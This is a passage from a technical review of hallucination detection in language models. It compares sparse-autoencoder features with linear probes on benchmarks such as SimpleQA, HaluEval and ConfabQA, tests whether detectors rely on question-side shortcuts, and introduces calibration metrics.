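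Scores are lower on harder names. On Che and Li's held-out Wikidata names, the better of the two recognition features in the same model scored only 0.874. Galeone and colleagues wrote harder items, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", but used them to test steering, not to compare detectors. With only 50 real names, a feature that never misfired on them could still have an underlying false-positive rate of up to about 7%.

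### One feature against a probe on harder questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison on the chat version of Gemma 2. Each item, taken from the SQuAD dataset, has a passage and a question, and the detector has to predict whether the passage contains the answer. The researchers used 2,000 items to train a linear probe and to pick the best single features from a dictionary of 131,000. On new SQuAD items, the probe was right about 90% of the time and the best features about 80%.

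Other tests used data that neither kind of detector had been trained on. One set mentions a person and then asks for their age. Half the people are celebrities, such as Gerard Butler, and the rest have unknown names, such as Tania Scott, so this is close to a test of entity recognition. The probe did badly, and a few of the top features from layer 31 did considerably better, though someone with only SQuAD labels would not know which features to trust.

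At layer 20, both the probe and the top SQuAD features failed on the celebrity set. When the researchers searched layer 20 again using the celebrity data, they found features that worked well. The dictionary already contained a good detector of famous names, but the researchers had chosen other features when they used the SQuAD labels. The result of comparing features with probes can therefore depend on which labels were used to choose the features.

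Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single feature elsewhere. When Heindrich and colleagues trained on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, results on the other datasets varied too much to show which method was better.

This is the closest thing to a fair comparison between one feature and one probe. The probe scored about 10 points higher on familiar data but lost that advantage on unfamiliar data. The test doesn't measure hallucination directly, because the labels describe the question rather than the model's answer.

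### Many features on GPT-4o's answers

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025), who work at OpenAI, used the activations of an earlier version of GPT-4o. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose because they were hard for GPT-4o.

They sampled five answers to each question, had a language model grade them against the answer key, and kept only questions whose five answers were all right or all wrong. They then drew 10,000 answers, half of them correct, to about 6,000 of these questions. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

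This selection makes the task easier in two ways. It drops the questions that GPT-4o answers correctly only some of the time. It also gives every answer to a question the same label, so a detector could succeed by predicting whether GPT-4o can answer the question, without evaluating the answer.

The SAE had 512,000 features, of which about 64 were active per token on average. Tillman and Mossing trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. To score a whole answer, they took each feature's highest activation on any token (max-pooling). They then kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between right and wrong answers and fitted a logistic regression to them.

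Max-pooling suits features because most of them are zero most of the time. If a feature reaches 8 on one token out of 40 and is zero on the rest, its maximum is 8 and its average is only 0.2, so the maximum preserves the signal. Raw activations are almost never zero, and their maximum over 40 tokens picks up a lot of noise. In line with this, max-pooling clearly helped the SAE classifier and made raw probes worse.

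Tillman and Mossing compared the SAE classifier with a raw probe on the last token, a "prompted" probe, and GPT-4o's own judgement. For the prompted probe, they added text asking whether the passage contained a hallucination and read the activations just before the model replied. On SimpleQA, all the probes did much better than asking GPT-4o. Across the study's tasks, the prompted probe generally needed the fewest labels. With plenty of labels, the SAE classifier roughly matched it, and both tended to beat the raw probe. Combining the SAE with the extra prompt added little.

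An SAE classifier can beat a raw probe, at least one that sees only the last token. The classifier used 1,000 features, so this result isn't evidence that a single feature can do the same. Performance did not depend much on the exact number, and 10 features were competitive for detecting harassment, but that was a moderation task, not hallucination detection.

Tillman and Mossing tested distribution shift only on moderation data. They trained on English and tested on other languages, or trained on one conversation format and tested on another. The SAE classifier transferred worse than the raw probe in two of the four comparisons. These tests don't show whether the SimpleQA detectors would work on other factual questions.

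### HalluSAE and its baselines

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, report the best SAE result on open-model hallucinations, using Gemma 2 9B. Their method first finds the layers where the feature activations for hallucinated and correct answers move apart, which turn out to be layers 23 to 35 of 42. It then scores each feature in those layers by how much it pushes the model towards the wrong answer:

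C = s · d·(u_wrong − u_correct)

Here s is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and the two u vectors are the directions that raise the scores of the wrong and the right answer token. If s is 8, and each unit of activation along d adds 0.05 to the wrong token's score and subtracts 0.02 from the right token's score, then C is 8 × 0.07 = 0.56. Chen and colleagues kept the 100 features with the largest average scores and trained a logistic regression on them.

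One of these features is most active when Gemma wrongly gives the year 1993, and another when it swaps people such as Tesla and Edison. They are not entity-recognition features.

| Detector | What it reads | HaluEval (same dataset) | TriviaQA (new dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 100 SAE features from 13 layers | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope | Raw activations from 6 layers, small neural network | 0.844 | 0.789 |
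| SAPLMA | Raw activations from layer 35, linear probe | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 sampled answers | 0.628 | 0.719 |

The AUROC of 0.929 is well above the alternatives, but the raw-activation baselines are weak. The linear probe uses one layer while HalluSAE uses thirteen, and that layer may be a poor choice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied many other tasks on the same model in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that raw probes worked best at layer 20. HaloScope's network has 21,504 inputs and about 11 million weights in its first layer but only 1,260 training examples, so it could easily overfit. The comparison lacks a regularized linear probe on raw activations from the same 13 layers. Without one, we can't tell whether the gain comes from the SAE, the extra layers or the way Chen and colleagues picked the features.

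The paper's own tests suggest that the features' performance depends on how they are selected. With features chosen at random from the same layers, AUROC on HaluEval fell to 0.76. Well-chosen features gave 0.81 even in the early layers, 0 to 12, slightly better than the linear probe at layer 35.

High scores on HaluEval may also come from the wording of the answers. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that a classifier given only an embedding of the text beat a detector based on the internals of Llama 3.3 70B on that dataset. Chen and colleagues' grading instructions refer to Gemma's responses, which suggests that Gemma wrote the answers, so the problem may be smaller in their version. But none of their eight baselines is a classifier trained on the text alone.

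On TriviaQA, where HaluEval's quirks can't raise the score, the lead over HaloScope shrinks to 0.015. That is too small to rely on given the inconsistencies in the paper. The main text describes 1,440 training and 360 test examples, but an appendix gives 1,260 and 270, and the same appendix once gives the TriviaQA result as 0.840 instead of 0.804.

### Do SAE features help probes in general?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether someone who trains several kinds of probe and uses the one that does best on validation data would get a better detector by including SAE classifiers among the options. They used 113 classification tasks, mostly on Gemma 2 9B, with a check on Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks ranged from naming an athlete's sport to judging whether a supplied answer to a science question was right.

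The imagined user picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled, because a dictionary of meaningful features should make it easier to find the right pattern. They found no average gain in any of these conditions.

SAE classifiers also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. A feature can therefore respond to a narrower concept than its human-readable label describes.

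These results seem to conflict with Tillman and Mossing's, but pooling explains part of the difference. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, SAE classifiers beat the other methods on 2.2% of tasks. Max-pooling the SAE features over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. When the raw probes could also use multiple tokens, by learning which to weight most, the SAE classifiers' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Tillman and Mossing compared their SAE classifier only with last-token probes and simple pooling of raw activations, so a raw probe with learned weights might have matched it on SimpleQA.

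Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, made a similar comparison on hallucinations using RAGTruth, a set of answers that people have checked against source documents. The table gives AUROC for answers by Llama 2 7B.

| Detector | Questions | Writing from data | Summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
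| Linear probe on raw activations | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| SAE classifier | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Flag every "writing from data" answer | – | – | – | 0.71 |

The probe and the SAE classifier perform almost equally well within each kind of task. The differences are too small to interpret, particularly since the probe's AUROC always equals its precision or recall, which suggests that the researchers computed AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Llama hallucinated in 86% of the "writing from data" answers and about half of the others, so a rule based only on the type of task matches the SAE classifier on the combined data (last row).

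Neither detector transferred from RAGTruth to SQuAD, where the probe scored 0.51 and the SAE classifier 0.48. The errors in these tests are conflicts with a supplied document, and there is no reason to expect a feature for familiar names to detect them. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrower targets, and their first example is whether a model knows a given entity.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses an SAE classifier to detect conflicts with source documents. It max-pools the features and fits a simple additive model to the ones most informative about the label. The classifier again uses many features chosen with hallucination labels, so its results are also limited evidence about a single recognition feature.

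### Do massive activations undermine these results?

A flaw in SAEs could in principle distort all of these comparisons. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, often at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that these activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important to the model did not reappear in another run.

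This probably matters little for the Gemma results. Of the ten models Delisle and Tan tested, Gemma 2 2B and 9B were the least affected, and 87% and 92% of their top 50 features reappeared, respectively. Google's published dictionaries for Gemma 2, which most of the studies here use, also showed almost none of the distortion in reconstruction error. In addition, "important" here means that deleting the feature harms the model's predictions, whereas Ferrando and colleagues chose features by how well they separate names.

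Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers on 20 SAE features with and without a correction for the problem. The correction changed average accuracy over four tasks by less than one percentage point in every model. This suggests that it would make little difference to Tillman and Mossing's classifier either, even though GPT-4o's SAE belongs to a type that the problem affected badly in several other models.

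A single feature may not reappear when an SAE is retrained. Even with the correction, only 44–68% of all features in a dictionary had a close match in another training run. A particular recognition feature might therefore disappear or split into several, while a probe retrained on the same labels should change little. Heindrich and colleagues found that their probes were very similar across training samples.

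### The comparison nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have compared known-name or unknown-name features with long-text probes on the same answers. Obeso and colleagues included no SAE features among their baselines.

The gap of 0.17 between Ferrando and colleagues' 73.2 (an AUROC of 0.732) and Obeso and colleagues' 0.90 could come from any of several differences between the tests. The first figure is for a feature that detects uncertain answers, not an entity-recognition feature, and was measured on a 2-billion-parameter model's short answers. The second was measured on names and dates in long answers from a 70-billion-parameter model with trained adapters.

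A direct test is feasible on Gemma 2 9B, since Ferrando and colleagues found recognition features in it and Obeso and colleagues trained probes on it. The test would score both detectors on the same names in the same long answers, along with the best single feature chosen using the long-answer labels. If that feature performed nearly as well as the probe while the recognition features did much worse, the labels would explain most of the gap. If it also did much worse, a single direction from the dictionary would not be enough to match the probe. The comparison could cover only names, so it would leave out the dates and numbers that make up many of the errors Obeso and colleagues count.

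### Labels and computing

The detectors also differ in what they cost to build and run.

| Detector | Labels | Computing in advance | Computing per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entity-recognition feature | Thousands of names, graded automatically from a database | An SAE, unless a public one exists | One weighted sum |
| SAE classifier | About 1,300 to 8,000 graded answers in the studies above | An SAE, unless a public one exists | One weighted sum per feature |
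| Linear probe on long answers | 2,000 to about 22,000 long answers with each entity checked | Very little | One weighted sum |
| Prompted probe | Graded answers, but fewer for the same accuracy | Very little | A second reading of the answer |

Labels are easiest to get for recognition features, because a program can compare a model's answers with Wikidata, whereas someone has to check each entity in a long answer against the web. But if nobody has published an SAE for the model, training one takes a lot of compute. A probe doesn't need an SAE, and Kantamneni and colleagues' results with scarce data give no reason to expect an SAE classifier to need fewer labels than a probe.

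The amount of computation a detector needs depends on how many SAE features it uses. HalluSAE uses 100, which takes about 360,000 multiplications per token. Computing all 131,072 features at all 13 layers would take about 6 billion, compared with roughly 9 billion for Gemma 2 9B itself. A detector can skip the features it doesn't use if each feature in the SAE has its own threshold, but if the SAE keeps only the 64 highest scores, the detector has to compute every score to find them. Tillman and Mossing avoided this by switching to a fixed threshold after training. Chen and colleagues report relative compute of 2.3 for HalluSAE, 1.3 for the linear probe and 10.8 for semantic entropy.

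## Controlled tests of what the signals track

A detector could score well by responding to a familiar name or to the wording of the question instead of to truth, because models are right more often about famous people than about obscure ones, and some kinds of question are easier than others. Ordinary benchmarks mix these cues. Several research groups have tried to separate them, mostly in open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

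### Errors that draw on what the model has learned

Cheang and colleagues call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it draws on what the model has learned about the subject, as when a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. They call other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations, as when a model gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing.

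They asked the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete sentences about people in Wikidata. The sentences asked for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the birthplace examples illustrate the idea but are not in the data. For each wrong answer, the researchers ran the prompt again while blocking attention to the subject's name, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

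JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8, and blocking the name "Obama" lowers it to 0.1. If we group all other words together, the divergence is about 0.28. If blocking "Johnston" only lowers "Portland" from 0.10 to 0.08, the divergence is about 0.0006.

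The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. Errors above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

In Llama, 16% of the errors were associated, and the share was higher for well-known people. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up 29% of the errors in this group. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors.

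These shares depend on a fairly strict cut-off, the average for correct answers. Some correct answers also fall below it, so some "unassociated" errors may depend on the name as much as many correct answers do.

### Detection scores for the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors each time. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

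| Score | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the attention paid to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral's best probe showed the same gap, scoring 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones. At a fixed threshold, Llama's last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated errors while wrongly flagging 7.5% of correct answers. It caught only 43% of associated errors, even at a threshold that wrongly flagged 23% of correct answers.

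Associated errors are still harder to detect with repeated sampling. When the researchers scored the consistency of five sampled answers to each prompt, AUROC was 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

A single overall score can hide this weakness. The AUROC for a mixed set of errors is the average over the two kinds, weighted by how common each is. With Llama's mix, a detector that scored 0.93 and 0.69 would have an overall AUROC of

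0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89

Even this is optimistic, because a single probe would have to handle both kinds of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of the two, AUROC on the unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

Page views, in the last row of the table, require no access to the model, yet they come within 0.06 of the best probe on unassociated errors. Much of what the probes detect in these errors could therefore be how well known the subject is. This may not hold for every dataset, since page views predicted accuracy much worse than a probe did in Gottesman and Geva's test on PopQA.

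On associated errors, page views are no better than chance, so the 0.69 must come from something else, which could be a weak signal of truth or the type of fact requested. The prompts have the form "The name of the father of [subject] is", so the request comes before the name and can affect the activations at both tokens. If Llama makes more associated errors about fathers than about birth dates, a probe could score above chance by detecting the type of fact requested. Cheang and colleagues did not include a predictor based on the request alone.

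### Does the method assume its own result?

Cheang and colleagues conclude that associated errors and correct answers arise through the same recall process. But they used attention from the name to define associated errors, so we would expect that attention to matter for these errors. They acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, in which they corrupted the activations at the name and, separately, at the last token of the prompt. Both strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, and had much less effect on unassociated errors.

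This reply only partly answers the objection. In these models, the name can influence the answer only through attention, so if blocking that attention barely changes an answer, corrupting the name should barely change it either. The last-token test is less closely tied to the definition, though the last token also contains any information that attention has moved there from the name.

The choice of errors also limits what the detection results show. Errors that depend on the name as strongly as correct answers do are likely to resemble correct answers inside the model. The results show that such errors exist and that these detectors mostly miss them, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens.

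Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, reached a similar conclusion without blocking attention. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and a university, and trained small models on half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They then tested detectors using people the models had never seen. Some detectors, including a linear probe at the best layer, did well when ρ was 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ approached 0.9. The same happened when they trained the existing model SmolLM2-1.7B on the invented people.

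At a ρ of 0.9, however, guessing from the surname would be right at least 90% of the time. A detector that rates such a guess as reliable is only slightly wrong, so this experiment mainly tests whether detectors can distinguish a good guess from a learned fact.

Their test on real questions is closer to the Obama case. For each SimpleQA question, Wang and colleagues took a model's most common answer out of ten and measured how often the entities in the question and the answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

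J = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

If one entity appears in 300 articles, the other in 200 and both in 100, then J = 100/400 = 0.25. They divided the questions into five groups by J. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector, including the linear probes, did worse as J rose, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. The models they tested, which also included GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, became more confident and more consistent as J rose. Co-occurrence is only a rough measure of what a model has learned, but this result doesn't depend on how Cheang and colleagues defined their classes.

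### Errors about famous subjects

Entity-recognition features would probably do badly on associated errors, though this is an inference because no study seems to have tested it. The known-name feature is active on familiar names, and most associated errors are about people with familiar names. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude would fail in the same way, since recognizing Andrej Karpathy helped suppress a refusal that Claude should have given.

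Cheang and colleagues trained a probe at the name to detect associated errors, and it scored only 0.65. A recognition feature sits at the same token, but researchers choose it to separate known names from unknown ones. As a rough guess, it would probably score closer to 0.48, the score for page views.

Trained probes also miss most associated errors, so their advantage here is modest. But all three probes in the table use activations from before the model generates the answer. Probes that use activations from the answer itself, like those of Orgad and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues, might catch more of these errors. Testing this would only require running them on the same data.

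### What the question alone reveals

A question contains clues about how hard it is. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well these clues alone predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. They used a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to turn each question into a vector, then trained a classifier on the vectors. The encoder is far too small to hold much factual knowledge and has no access to Llama, so any success must come from the question itself. They compared this classifier with a small neural network trained on Llama's own activations.

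| Test set | Question only (AUROC) | Probe on Llama (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics seen in training | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka, all questions | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, new topics and no two-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.73 |

On ParaRel, Llama's accuracy varies widely by topic, and a classifier can learn which topics Llama is good at. This shortcut mostly disappeared when the test questions covered new topics. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.18, but its lead over the question-only classifier doubled from 0.06 to 0.12. The probe therefore uses some information from inside Llama, though this is hard to see on an ordinary benchmark.

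A much simpler score did better than the probe on new topics. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and computed the score from the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. The score reached 0.73 on ParaRel and 0.76 on Mintaka.

### ConfabQA and the margin over the question

Dates are a particularly strong clue. Suppose a benchmark combines easy historical facts with events after the model's training cutoff. The model gets most of the old facts right and most of the new ones wrong, so a probe can score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

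To avoid this, Kazei designed ConfabQA, the 784-question set used for the Qwen refusal counts given earlier. The questions cover science, history, culture and cinema, and fall into three groups: 143 well-known facts from before the cutoff, 153 obscure facts from before the cutoff, and 488 facts from after it. The obscure facts were probably in the training data, but a small model often gets them wrong, so researchers can use them to study errors without the date indicating which answers are wrong.

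Kazei compared each probe with four predictors that have no access to the activations. One uses the words of the question, and another uses simple properties such as its length and the year it mentions. The third adds the question's domain, and the fourth adds both its domain and its difficulty group. The useful figure is the probe's margin over the best of the four. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B, with each probe at its best layer.

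| What the probe predicts | Best question-only predictor | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts only | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

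The correctness probe's 82.4% accuracy is 12.4 points better than always predicting "incorrect", but the question alone accounts for 10 of those points, leaving a margin of about 2 points. On repeated balanced samples, this margin averaged 4.3 points for all questions but remained indistinguishable from zero for pre-cutoff questions. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B also had margins of only about 2 points on the full set.

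The probe did better by 7.4 points at predicting whether Qwen would decline or give a wrong answer. The margin was 16.3 points for Gemma but only 2.2 for Llama, which declined so often that always predicting a refusal was already 92% accurate.

Refusals should be easier to predict than correctness, because a model's activations must produce its refusals but may not represent whether its answers are correct. Qwen's probe reads the last layer just before the model generates the first word of its reply. When Kazei converted the probe's direction into scores for words, the top ten were all versions of "as", the usual first word of Qwen's refusals. The probe therefore seems to detect how the reply will begin, which doesn't require a general representation of which questions Qwen can answer.

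### Why Llama's margin is larger

On other datasets, the correctness probe gained much more for Llama than for Qwen.

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B (points) | Llama 3.2 3B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | +4.4 | +24.9 |
| PopQA, refusals removed | +3.3 | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA | +9.6 | +21.3 |
| TriviaQA, refusals removed | +9.4 | +17.7 |

Most of Llama's lead over Qwen comes from separating right answers from wrong ones. Llama refuses to answer far more often, and these tests count a refusal as incorrect, but the margins stay large when refusals are excluded. Model size doesn't explain the lead either, since Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

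Kazei concludes that Llama's activations hold much richer information about correctness than Qwen's, but the accuracies behind the margins suggest a more cautious reading. With refusals removed, the PopQA probes performed almost equally well, with 82% accuracy for Llama and 79% for Qwen. The best question-only predictor reached 62% for Llama and 76% for Qwen. Kazei argues that the question-only predictors don't explain the gap between the two margins, but on PopQA they account for about 14 of its 17 points. On TriviaQA they account for about 3.5 of the 8.4 points, and better probe performance accounts for the rest.

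A small margin also doesn't prove that a model has no signal of its own. If Qwen usually fails on the same types of question, a signal inside Qwen and the wording of the question will lead to the same predictions, so the signal will add little to the score.

Text predictors can also be too weak. Kazei describes these as probably a lower bound on what a text classifier could do. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, illustrates the risk. From the prompt and the first 48 tokens of a reply, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for surface features and 0.64 for a word-based classifier. But the probe's advantage across questions did not hold against every predictor that used the visible text, and a fine-tuned language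 model was a stronger text predictor.

### Transfer to other datasets

Kazei checked whether correctness probes rely on shortcuts specific to one dataset by training probes separately on ConfabQA, PopQA and TriviaQA and testing each on the other two datasets without retraining. The margins below are measured against always predicting the most common label in the test data, not against a predictor that sees only the question.

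| Model | Same dataset (points) | Other datasets (points) | Transfers that beat the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | 3 of 6 |

Llama's probes kept 81% of their margin, while the average margins for Gemma and Qwen became negative. A Gemma probe trained on ConfabQA was right on only 38% of PopQA questions, compared with 80% for always predicting "incorrect".

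Accuracy may make the probe's failure on Gemma look worse than it is. Gemma answers correctly less often on PopQA than on ConfabQA, so a probe could rank the PopQA answers reasonably well and still classify too many of them as correct. Measuring AUROC would show whether this is happening, and adjusting the threshold would fix it.

The probe's successful transfer on Llama is also hard to interpret. Kazei removed refusals from the tests within each dataset, but the transfer test counts them as incorrect, and Llama declined 63% of the PopQA questions. A probe that detects an upcoming refusal could therefore transfer well without separating right answers from wrong ones.

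### Some relations invite invention

The type of fact requested also affects whether a model invents an answer about a subject it has never encountered. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tested this on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The test covered 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation, with 200 invented subjects for each. The correct response was always to decline.

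The study predicted that models would invent answers more often for linear relations. A relation is linear if one simple formula can turn the model's vector for a subject, s, into something close to its vector for the answer, o. The researchers fitted the formula on real facts:

ô = W·s + b

They then measured linearity on other real facts as

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

If the subject's own vector has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the answer's and the formula raises it to 0.9, that fact contributes 0.8. In the study's examples, the constellation relation scores 0.92 and the chief executive relation 0.62. The idea is that a formula that works for most stars will also produce a plausible constellation for a nonexistent star. To name a chief executive, the model has to rely more on what it has learned about the particular company.

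In all four models, relations that were more linear had higher hallucination rates. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, so linearity accounts for roughly 34–71% of the variation in hallucination rate between relations. The pattern also appeared in two larger Mistral models, with 24 and 123 billion parameters.

The evidence is correlational and covers only 15 relations. Linear relations may also have fewer possible answers. A constellation may be easier to guess than a chief executive's name, for example, because there are only 88 constellations, while a chief executive could have almost any name. The researchers found that linearity still helped to predict hallucinations after they accounted for simple statistics about the answers, but they could not fully separate the effect of linearity from that of having fewer possible answers.

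Every subject here was invented, so name recognition can't fully explain the model's refusals. A feature that perfectly detected unknown names would be active on all of them and would correctly flag any answer as a hallucination, but it would not predict which questions the model refuses.

On real subjects, the study found that answers about more linear relations were more often correct. A probe trained on such questions could learn to associate linear relations with correct answers. It would then give low hallucination scores to the questions on which models most readily invent facts about unknown subjects. No study appears to have tested this.

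### Does detection show self-knowledge?

The long-text probes of Obeso and colleagues lost only a little accuracy when applied to text written by another model. This gives a reason to doubt that a successful error probe is evidence that a model has information about its own knowledge, as researchers sometimes treat it. If the probe detected such information, a detector with access to the answering model should have an advantage over one that uses a different model.

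In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, have an advantage in predicting their own correctness. They fine-tuned each model to predict whether it would answer multiple-choice questions correctly, and whether the other would. When the predictor saw only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting its own results. When the predictor also saw the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

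An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the past results of eight models had an AUROC that was on average 0.04 higher than that of predictors trained for each model separately. A record of what models in general get right seems to be more useful for this task than any information a model contains about itself.

But this doesn't rule out self-knowledge. Models train on much of the same text and tend to fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B and found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that perfectly predicted whether Gemma would be right would therefore also be correct about Llama roughly 80% of the time, without any information from Llama.

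To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on all the questions but tested them on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On the full test sets, a probe on a model's own activations had no general advantage over a probe on another model's. On the factual questions where the models disagreed, the probe on the model's own activations was better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. This advantage appeared from the early-to-middle layers onwards, as we would expect if it comes from recalling facts. The probe had no consistent advantage on mathematics.

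The size of this advantage is hard to interpret because some of the 5% may come from the other model's probe doing worse. If Gemma's activations contain a signal of whether Gemma will be right, that signal will mislead a probe that uses them to predict whether Llama will be right, on the questions that only one of the models gets right. But this could only happen if the activations held information about the particular model's knowledge, so the result is still evidence of such information. Both kinds of probe also did much worse on these questions than on the full sets.

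These tests use only the question, so they concern what a model can recall, not whether a particular answer is true. A stricter control compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which holds the name, wording and difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that a signal remains in this comparison, and Orgad and colleagues raised accuracy by using a probe to choose among 30 answers to each question. Probes can therefore respond to the answer itself, although they may be detecting that the model is more certain when it writes the right one.

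## Calibration and the decision to answer or abstain

To decide whether to show an answer, mark it as doubtful or withhold it, a system needs the detector's score to reflect the probability that the answer is wrong. AUROC doesn't measure whether it does. If a probe scores every correct answer between 0.97 and 0.98 and every hallucination above 0.99, its AUROC is 1.0, but its scores, read as probabilities, give every correct answer at least a 97% chance of being hallucinated.

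### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares scores with how often the answers turn out to be hallucinated. Researchers sort the answers into bins by score, measure the gap in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share hallucinated in bin b − average score in bin b|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a correct answer:

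Brier = (1/N) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower values are better for both. Suppose a detector scores five answers at 0.8, three of which are hallucinated, and five at 0.2, one of which is hallucinated. The table compares these scores with two alternatives for the same ten answers.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
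| 0.4 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Lowering the score of 0.8 to 0.6 removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking unchanged. But giving every answer a score of 0.4 would also produce an ECE of zero, although that score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE is therefore only useful alongside a good AUROC or Brier score.

ECE can also change with the number of bins, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. The Brier score depends on how common hallucinations are. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, a detector that always outputs 0.05 has a Brier score of about 0.05, which looks excellent. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) describes a common remedy, the skill score, which measures the improvement over such a constant detector. In the table, the constant detector's Brier score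 is 0.24, so the second row has a skill score of 1 − 0.20/0.24 ≈ 0.17.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Researchers can recalibrate a detector by labelling a new set of answers and fitting a function from its scores to the observed frequencies. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) warns against reusing the training data, because this makes the calibration look better than it is.

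Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and c:

p = σ(a·z + c)

For a probe, z is the weighted sum before the sigmoid. A score of 0.98 comes from a z of 3.89. If the fit gives a = 0.5 and c = −0.5, the new score is σ(1.45) ≈ 0.81. As long as a is positive, the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same.

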